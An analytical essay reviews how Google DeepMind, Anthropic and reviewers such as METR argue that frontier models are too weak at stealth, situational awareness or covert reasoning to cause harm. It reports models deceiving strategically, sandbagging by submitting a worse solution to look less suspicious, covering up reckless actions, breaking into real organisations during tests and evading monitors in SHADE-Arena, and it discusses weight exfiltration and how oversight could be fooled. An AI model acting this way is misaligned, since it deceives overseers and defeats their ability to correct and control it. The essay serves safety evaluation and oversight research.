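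But the difference between an accident and sabotage may not help DeepMind much. Reviewers who miss an accidental flaw in an update would also miss the same flaw if it were deliberate. A saboteur would need the engineering skill to know which flaw would do great damage, but wouldn't necessarily need exceptional stealth. CrowdStrike and Knight Capital are therefore good evidence against the premise as DeepMind worded it. But they don't show how often a deliberate attempt would succeed, and companies install vast numbers of software changes without a disaster.

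The reviewers also looked for ways a model could do harm without stealth or situational awareness. In one scenario, a safety researcher runs a test in an environment accidentally connected to the internet and gives the model too much access. To do harm there, the model would need hacking skill and the ability to plan, while the other two abilities would only help.

The Claude models that broke into real organisations were in test environments of this kind, and one of them barely considered that its target might be real. The damage fell far short of any definition of severe harm. The incidents therefore support the reviewers' account of how such harm could start, but they don't show that it would become severe.

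Even if Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm itself, it might make it easier for a later model to do so. An AI system that helps write the software that tests and monitors its successors could weaken those checks, either on purpose or because its users trust it too much. The reviewers think a misaligned model doing this deliberately would probably need situational awareness but not top human-level stealth, since it could produce more code than people can check. They rate the chance of this as low to moderate but rising.

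### Abilities that developers are trying to build

DeepMind expected its argument to cover Gemini 2.5 Pro's immediate successors for about four months. Barrett and colleagues call this limit informal, because DeepMind doesn't tie it to anything measurable. By Anthropic's estimate, the length of task that leading models can complete roughly doubles in that time. That growth might be harmless if the model was far below the danger line, but the human scores are too few and noisy to show how far below it was.

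The more basic problem is that the argument depends on models lacking abilities that DeepMind is trying to create. An AI agent is more useful if it understands the environment it works in. Stealth takes creativity and planning, which customers also want. A model has to understand what people believe in order to deceive them, and the same understanding makes it better at ordinary conversation.

Barrett and colleagues therefore want the argument to include a statement of which observed behaviour would invalidate it. For example, DeepMind could have said in May 2025 that the argument would no longer hold once a model solved a certain number of the awareness tests. Readers could then tell whether Gemini 3 Pro's score of three out of eleven was reassuring.

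### How DeepMind used the argument later

DeepMind continued to use the argument in late 2025. In the September version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's policy for dangerous abilities, it described its levels for misalignment as exploratory and set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. In its November report on Gemini 3 Pro, it repeated that severe harm would require top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness. It concluded that the model had not reached the relevant level, but treated this as an additional check. DeepMind considered its tests of whether models can automate AI research a more mature way to manage the same risk.

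The commentary *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* says that DeepMind reported gains on misalignment tests for its next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but judged it too inconsistent to reach the level. Inconsistency offers limited reassurance, because many copies of a model may make many attempts.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, gives the argument a more formal role. It now includes a "Stealth and Situational Awareness" level, which a model reaches when DeepMind can no longer rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control. If a model is below this and every other level, DeepMind considers the risk acceptable because the model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm.

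Once a model is above the level, DeepMind reassesses the risk periodically and can consider the model's inclinations, its abilities and the defences around it. DeepMind may also accept the risk if it thinks the model is very unlikely to be inclined to do harm. Clymer and colleagues predicted this shift from arguments about inability to arguments about control and trustworthiness.

The level also sets a lower bar than the original argument did, requiring enough stealth to get around "basic oversight mechanisms" rather than the stealth of the most skilled humans. Barrett and colleagues recommended this change, but DeepMind probably didn't make it in response to them, because the same wording was in the Gemini 3 Pro report five months before the review appeared. A lower bar makes the argument safer, since fewer dangerous models fall below it, but the argument will also stop applying sooner.

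### The case under the omnipotence test

If Gemini 2.5 Pro suddenly knew everything and could bring about any outcome, it would have complete situational awareness and no need for stealth. Both of the inabilities that DeepMind relied on would disappear, and its argument doesn't address what the model would do then. DeepMind deliberately made an argument that holds even if the model is misaligned, because nobody yet knows how to prove convincingly that a model is aligned.

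DeepMind does not require its plans to pass the omnipotence test. Shah and colleagues write that their approach "does not need to be robust to arbitrarily capable AI systems". They expect AI abilities to grow without large sudden jumps as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually, so they prepare for the next few generations of models and leave more powerful ones for later. Yudkowsky would object that this makes safety depend on a guess about how AI will develop.

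Shah and colleagues avoid one of the guesses he warns against. They don't assume any limit on how much progress can happen in a given time, because AI might speed up its own development. The four-month period in the inability argument fits poorly with this, since four months of accelerated progress could bring several generations' worth of gains. The 2026 framework partly addresses the problem by allowing DeepMind to test more often when progress is fast.

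DeepMind's plan also has two lines of defence, in the order that Yudkowsky recommends. DeepMind first tries to train a model that doesn't pursue misaligned goals, then adds monitoring and access controls in case the training fails. The inability argument lets DeepMind use a model before knowing whether the training has worked, but it doesn't replace the training.

There was evidence that it had not fully worked with Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind reported that outside testers found the model had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". DeepMind's experts accepted that this could occasionally affect users, but thought it very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model wasn't capable enough at stealth and situational awareness.

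That judgement of the danger may well have been correct in November 2025. But under the omnipotence test, the tendency to deceive is a bug in the current model, however little harm it can do. DeepMind's answer works only while its models remain below the level. Before any later model with this tendency reaches the level, DeepMind will need to remove the tendency or build defences that hold against it.

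## Do developers still rely on inability now that models are stronger?

Google DeepMind made its inability argument for one model and its immediate successors. Anthropic assessed a similar danger four times between October 2025 and August 2026, as its models went from failing at tasks longer than tens of minutes to completing some that would take a specialist days. Its assessments show which claims of inability it dropped as its models improved and which it kept.

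In all four, the main danger is that a model sabotages the organisation using it. A model that writes much of a company's code and runs many of its experiments has plenty of chances to tamper with them. It could falsify safety research, hide a flaw in software for a later misaligned model to exploit, or copy its own weights to outside computers. Anthropic worries most about acts like these that would make a later catastrophe more likely.

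| Date | Model | What Anthropic thought the model couldn't do | Anthropic's rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Work reliably on highly complex tasks, or hide its reasoning while doing them | Very low, but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's tests, or plan complex sabotage in secret | Very low, but not negligible |
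| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Carry out complex tasks covertly and reliably | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Seriously undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to assess it | Low |

### Too unreliable to carry out a plan

In a pilot report on Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) began its argument with the model's general weakness. Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. It got two- and three-digit sums wrong and tried to receive payments at account numbers it had made up. Such a model would probably fail visibly if it attempted a multi-step sabotage plan.

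Opus 4 was also bad at keeping secrets. In a test called SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete a harmful side task while doing an ordinary job, without a monitor noticing. When Opus 4 reasoned in writing before acting, it couldn't avoid mentioning the side task.

Even in the pilot, inability was only one of Anthropic's arguments. Anthropic also argued that Opus 4 was unlikely to have dangerous goals that were consistent across conversations, that earlier and similar models had caused no such trouble, and that monitoring and security limited what the model could do. It warned that the risk could rise substantially if any one of these arguments weakened. The evidence was stronger for ruling out long, complicated plans than for ruling out a single harmful act, which requires neither sustained effort nor much strategic skill.

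Anthropic expected the argument to stop holding soon. It predicted that near-future models might be able to deliberately subvert many of its tests. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 already fell outside the report's scope, and Anthropic treated their evaluation awareness as a warning sign.

### What METR accepted and what it disputed

For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had access to an unredacted version of the report, an internal critique by another Anthropic team, and interviews with key employees. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 was very low and that the model was unreliable on complex tasks. But it only "mostly" agreed that the model couldn't hide its reasoning and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

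METR's main objection was that Opus 4 could in theory do a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without writing it down, and that Anthropic's tests would not reveal it. A model needs written steps to plan a complicated theft of its own weights, but perhaps not to recognise a test and behave well in it. METR therefore wanted Anthropic to state how complex a task had to be before the model could no longer hide what it was doing, for example as a task length.

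METR also disputed Anthropic's argument that a model would gain little by sandbagging to appear unreliable, since people would then use it less and give it less access. METR replied that a misaligned model might prefer to mislead researchers about the trend in abilities and wait for a better opportunity. It added that Anthropic had not described its training in enough detail to show that the training would have prevented sandbagging on long tasks. Training on short tasks might not stop a model from deliberately doing badly on long ones.

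Anthropic had also counted Opus 4's weakness against manipulative prompts as a sign of limited ability, but METR thought this showed barely anything about reliability. METR found it plausible that very expensive supporting software, such as a program that takes a vote among 1,000 attempts, could make the model reliable on many hour-long software tasks. It did not think this would make the model dangerous, because such tasks are still far easier than sabotage.

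METR asked Anthropic to specify which evidence was critical, so that readers would know what would change the conclusion if it were wrong. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 23 issues. The final version lists 12, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in response. None of the 12 was serious enough for METR to reject the conclusion.

A month later, in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about the pilot, Bowman (2025) said that current models could already do "a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitored them. According to the talk's summary, the usual approach of relying on limited ability, alignment and control was inadequate for the models of that time.

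### Too weak to fool the testers

By February 2026, Opus 4.6 could do many tasks that take specialists hours, though not with full reliability. In its *Sabotage Risk Report* on the model, Anthropic first argued that its training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals and that its tests had found none in Opus 4.6. It then argued from inability, saying the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests.

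This changes how inability supports the argument. In the pilot, Opus 4's weakness was part of the reason to expect sabotage to fail. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic explained that limits on ability more often helped indirectly, by giving the company confidence that fairly simple monitoring and testing would catch bad behaviour. In the story of the diamond, the guards have gone from claiming that the suspect can't walk to claiming that he lies so badly they would have noticed any plan to steal.

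Opus 4.6 was better at deception than Opus 4. In SHADE-Arena, it completed the side task without attracting attention in 18 per cent of attempts, even when the monitor could read its reasoning. If a plan required five such acts, each independent and equally likely to succeed, all five would succeed about once in 5,300 tries. The argument from inability was therefore still much stronger against long plans than against isolated acts.

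Anthropic did not consider this strong evidence. It had no human scores to compare with and no clear threshold for concern, and it had not fine-tuned the model to bring out its best performance. A second test measured whether the model could misbehave so rarely that testers would never see it. Anthropic had not tried hard enough to get the model's best performance on that test and had no confidence in the results.

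The company also pointed to the model's everyday mistakes, such as getting dates wrong and deleting files by accident. It reasoned that a model this careless would have accidentally shown some sign of a hidden goal in the many interactions that people or programs monitored. This is reasonable if hiding a goal takes constant effort, but a model could be careless with files and still have a habit of behaving well in tests. METR's point about instinctual reasoning applies to such a model too.

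One premise of the February argument turned out to be partly false. Anthropic had written that its training did not directly encourage models to make their written reasoning look a certain way. Two months later it disclosed that, in some training exercises for Opus 4.6, a technical error had given the software that assigns rewards access to that reasoning. A model rewarded partly for how its reasoning looks may learn to leave things out of it. Anthropic did not know how much difference the error had made.

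### Able to do everything except keep it secret

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave up most of what was left of the broader claim. In its April *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company acknowledged that the model might be capable of every task needed for the kinds of sabotage it had listed, given plenty of computing power, no monitoring and the freedom to fail and try again. Anthropic therefore stopped relying on limits to the model's abilities, except for its limited reliability and limited skill at acting covertly.

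The risk estimate for Mythos Preview was based on the chance that the model would attempt sabotage and the chance that an attempt would succeed despite Anthropic's safeguards. Weak covert skills support both parts of the estimate. If the model can't keep secrets, tests of its goals are more trustworthy, and so is the monitoring that would catch an attempt.

Anthropic looked for three covert skills:

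- **Reasoning without writing it down.** Mythos Preview did much better at mathematics and programming when it could reason in writing, which suggests that it would be worse at complex tasks if it had to keep its thoughts off the page. Anthropic conceded that subtle sandbagging might not require much reasoning.
- **Keeping a secret.** On SHADE-Arena runs with long written reasoning, the model succeeded unnoticed about 3.8 per cent of the time, up from roughly zero for earlier models. In another test, an AI investigator tried to get a password out of the model over a long conversation. No recent Claude model could reliably keep it.
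- **Choosing the right moment.** When told to act only if it was confident of success, Mythos Preview attempted just one SHADE-Arena task and succeeded unnoticed about 35 per cent of the time. The same instruction made it less successful on a second, similar test, so the better result may have been luck.

Anthropic also tested whether the model could take a harmless action at a chosen low rate, because a model that sabotaged only rarely could go undetected in testing. A model that misbehaved once in 10,000 sessions would have about a 90 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 test sessions without misbehaving, but would misbehave about 100 times in a million real sessions. Claude models managed a steady low rate only when they had an obvious outside source of random numbers or a ready-made method. Mythos Preview was worse at this task than its predecessor.

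That last result is reassuring only if the model was trying. Anthropic thought it unlikely that Mythos Preview had held back, since the model would have had to fake a believable pattern of scores across several tests without writing anything about it. But in one test of AI research skills, the model had several unfairly good solutions and deliberately submitted a worse one to look less suspicious.

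Fine-tuning, the usual remedy for sandbagging, doesn't work well for testing whether a model can get secrets past a monitor. A developer can train a model to write good code and see how well it does, but training it to evade a monitor may create the skill the developer meant to measure. Anthropic gave this as a reason not to do such training, and suggested instead training a model to have a hidden goal and watching whether the goal shows during ordinary use. So the claim of inability that Anthropic kept is harder to test than many of those it dropped.

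Anthropic had only "moderate" confidence that its monitoring would detect the actions most kinds of sabotage require. It had similar confidence that the model could not hide a dangerous goal from the company's tests.

An assessment can miss bad behaviour even when the model has no special talent for deception, simply because the testers never create the situation that triggers it. In one exercise, Anthropic trained a model so that it would put flaws into code only after working through several sessions with the same memory file. Nobody had trained the model to hide this behaviour or avoid discussing it, but Anthropic's audit still missed it. The company considered the result consistent with its view that audits may miss rare behaviour.

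Something similar had happened with Mythos Preview. Early versions sometimes took reckless measures to finish a difficult task and, in rare cases, seemed to cover them up. Anthropic admitted about its first internal use of the model, "We were not aware of the level of risk that the model posed". Employees noticed the worst behaviour while using the model for real work, and the test suite had not revealed it. Anthropic then added training against such behaviour and judged the final version its best-aligned model so far. But it thought the model probably posed a greater alignment-related risk than any earlier release, because people would trust it with harder work and leave it unsupervised for longer.

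### How the August claims depend on the first

Anthropic's next report, from August 2026, covers events up to 15 July. Its first claim about misalignment is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which Anthropic defines as a model's ability to intentionally undermine the oversight people use to evaluate it and limit the harm it does.

Other safety claims still depend on claims about what models can't do. Anthropic argues that its current models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment, partly because it saw none in earlier models trained in similar ways. It would have seen such misalignment if those models couldn't hide it. It applies the same reasoning, with less confidence, to bad behaviour that appears only in certain situations. It also argues that a model attempting sabotage would probably have to try several times, that monitors would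 cover many of the attempts, and that someone would notice at least one and respond.

An invented example shows how much depends on this premise. Suppose a developer begins with a 10 per cent suspicion that its model has seriously dangerous goals. A model with such goals would give itself away in testing 95 per cent of the time, and monitoring would stop it 95 per cent of the time if it got through testing. If the testers see nothing, the chance that the model has dangerous goals falls to

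0.1 × 0.05 ÷ (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9) ≈ 0.55 per cent,

and the chance that it has them and also gets past the monitoring is about 0.03 per cent.

Now suppose that the model is good at hiding, so testing and monitoring each catch it only 20 per cent of the time. After the same clean test results, the chance that it has dangerous goals is about 8.2 per cent, and the chance that it has them and also gets past monitoring is about 6.5 per cent. The second figure is more than 200 times higher than before, only because the model is better at hiding. Testing and monitoring are not separate safeguards here, because a model that hides well would be likely to get past both.

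Anthropic seems to recognise this. It thinks it is only somewhat likely that it could contain a model with severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment, and is much more confident that no such model exists.

### Why "very low" became "low"

When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it still rated the risk from misalignment as very low. The summary of the model's system card at first gave the rating as "low", but Anthropic (2026) corrected it to "very low" on 25 June to match the rest of the document. In August, the company raised the rating itself to "low".

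Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. In the September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave "increased uncertainty" as its reason, after disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The Hugging Face attack also made Anthropic less sure that seriously misaligned behaviour arises only when somebody deliberately trains a model for it.

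The incidents are weak evidence about whether models can hide, because the Claude models wrote out their reasoning in records that Anthropic kept while they broke into real organisations. The incidents are better evidence about what models are willing to do, which is the half of the estimate that arguments from inability don't address.

But nobody at Anthropic noticed the earliest break-in for months. A model that is bad at keeping secrets will still go uncaught if nobody reads what it wrote. Anthropic may watch everyday use of its models more closely than it watched these tests. Even so, the claim that "we would have seen it" depends on the people watching as well as on the model, and the incidents weaken the assumption that those people would notice.

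A gap in another safeguard supports the same conclusion. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, Anthropic also raised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after discovering that one of its filters against dangerous requests had had a gap for eleven months.

### Tests of automated research that models have outgrown

These reports list automated research as a separate danger. A model that could replace researchers might speed up AI development so much that people lose the chance to keep it safe, or might shift the balance of power between countries. Until recently, Anthropic could argue from test results that its models were too weak to replace researchers.

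By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests of research ability, meaning it did too well for them to show its limits. In one test, the model had to speed up a piece of code, and a 300-fold gain represented 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold gain with new supporting software, more than twice its gain with Anthropic's standard set-up. Even better software might have revealed more ability.

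The conclusion rested mainly on Anthropic's survey of 16 employees. None thought that better supporting software could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. They said it had trouble managing week-long tasks by itself and understanding the organisation's priorities. Their estimates of how much it increased their productivity ranged from 30 to 700 per cent.

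People who work with a model every day may notice weaknesses that a test misses. But 16 people is a small sample, and even if Anthropic had picked them at random, up to about 17 per cent of all staff could have disagreed with them, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Estimates of the productivity gain differed more than twentyfold, so the employees clearly weren't judging the same thing in the same way.

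Anthropic called its case for ruling out this danger "more tenuous than for any previous model". It placed Opus 4.6 in a grey zone where the margin of safety was unclear, and thought it highly probable that near-future models could cross the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, described the same model as far from able to *fully* automate research and rated the risk as very low. Both statements can be true, because the first concerns replacing a junior researcher, a much lower bar than replacing a research department. But this means a developer that can no longer claim inability at one bar can keep claiming it by moving to a higher one.

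In the August report, Anthropic applied a bar of this kind by asking whether AI had doubled the pace of progress compared with the time before AI assistance. It concluded that AI had not, although progress was accelerating. The blog post gives the rating for automated research as "low" and presents this as unchanged, but Anthropic had rated it "very low" in February. Anthropic also said in the post that it had noticeably less conviction because its best task-based tests had saturated.

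In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi reports that Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, compared with 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. The older Mythos Preview scored 54.8 per cent, so scores don't rise with every new model, and the 12-point gain may overstate the improvement. Anthropic has no plan to release Model 2, but a model kept inside the company could still speed up its research.

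A model can't saturate a measure of pace, but such a measure detects the danger only once it has started. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace on well-defined tasks has roughly doubled uses a later baseline and a narrower definition, so it isn't directly comparable with this threshold. Still, the estimate is close enough to the threshold that the claim of inability may no longer hold by the next report.

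### Weapons nobody has built before

Even within biological and chemical weapons, a developer can treat similar dangers very differently. For known weapons, Anthropic had stopped arguing from inability by February. It acknowledged that Opus 4.6 had a high level of biology and chemistry knowledge, and relied on filters that block dangerous requests, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, checks on users who get exemptions, and security for the model's weights. This is a control argument, and a failure like the eleven-month gap in a filter can invalidate it.

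Anthropic still claimed inability for new kinds of weapons, which could be far more destructive than COVID-19. It judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet give meaningful help to well-resourced groups trying to make them, or enough help to novices. The only safeguard it listed specifically for this danger was continued testing of the model's abilities, though the filters against known weapons might also block some requests for help with new ones.

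Anthropic rated this risk "low", with substantial uncertainty, and the other three dangers in the February report "very low". The danger for which it relied most plainly on inability was therefore also the one it was least comfortable about. This may be partly because, as with novel cyberattacks, nobody can write a good proxy task for a weapon that doesn't exist yet, and any group able to attempt one would already include experts. Those experts may need help with only one difficult step, so a model could be dangerous long before it could do the work alone.

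### When nobody can rule a danger out

A safety case starts from the presumption that a system is unsafe, so an inconclusive test can't count in the model's favour.

Anthropic adopted a version of this rule for automated research. It promised a sabotage report for every leading model more capable than Opus 4.5, written to the standard it had set for models above its research threshold. It said it wanted to avoid relying on difficult, subjective judgements about whether a model had crossed that threshold. This meant it no longer had to decide what Opus 4.6 couldn't do before deciding how carefully to examine it. Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework has a similar trigger for misalignment.

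The rule also affects how companies release models. In June, Anthropic released one new model in two configurations, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. The protection for most users therefore doesn't depend on the model being unable to do those tasks.

OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity, so it can't argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous in that field. Its safety case has to rest on restrictions and the model's behavior, although some of its models got past restrictions in July. For research, OpenAI could still point to limits in ability, because its best systems depended on human direction.

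A developer that adds safeguards before the evidence is conclusive avoids one of the guesses Yudkowsky warned about, because the safeguards are in place even if the developer is wrong about the model's limits. But the safeguards may also depend on the model's limits. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning works only while the model can't keep its plans out of what it writes, so a developer that replaces an inability argument with monitoring still has to show that the model is bad at hiding its plans.
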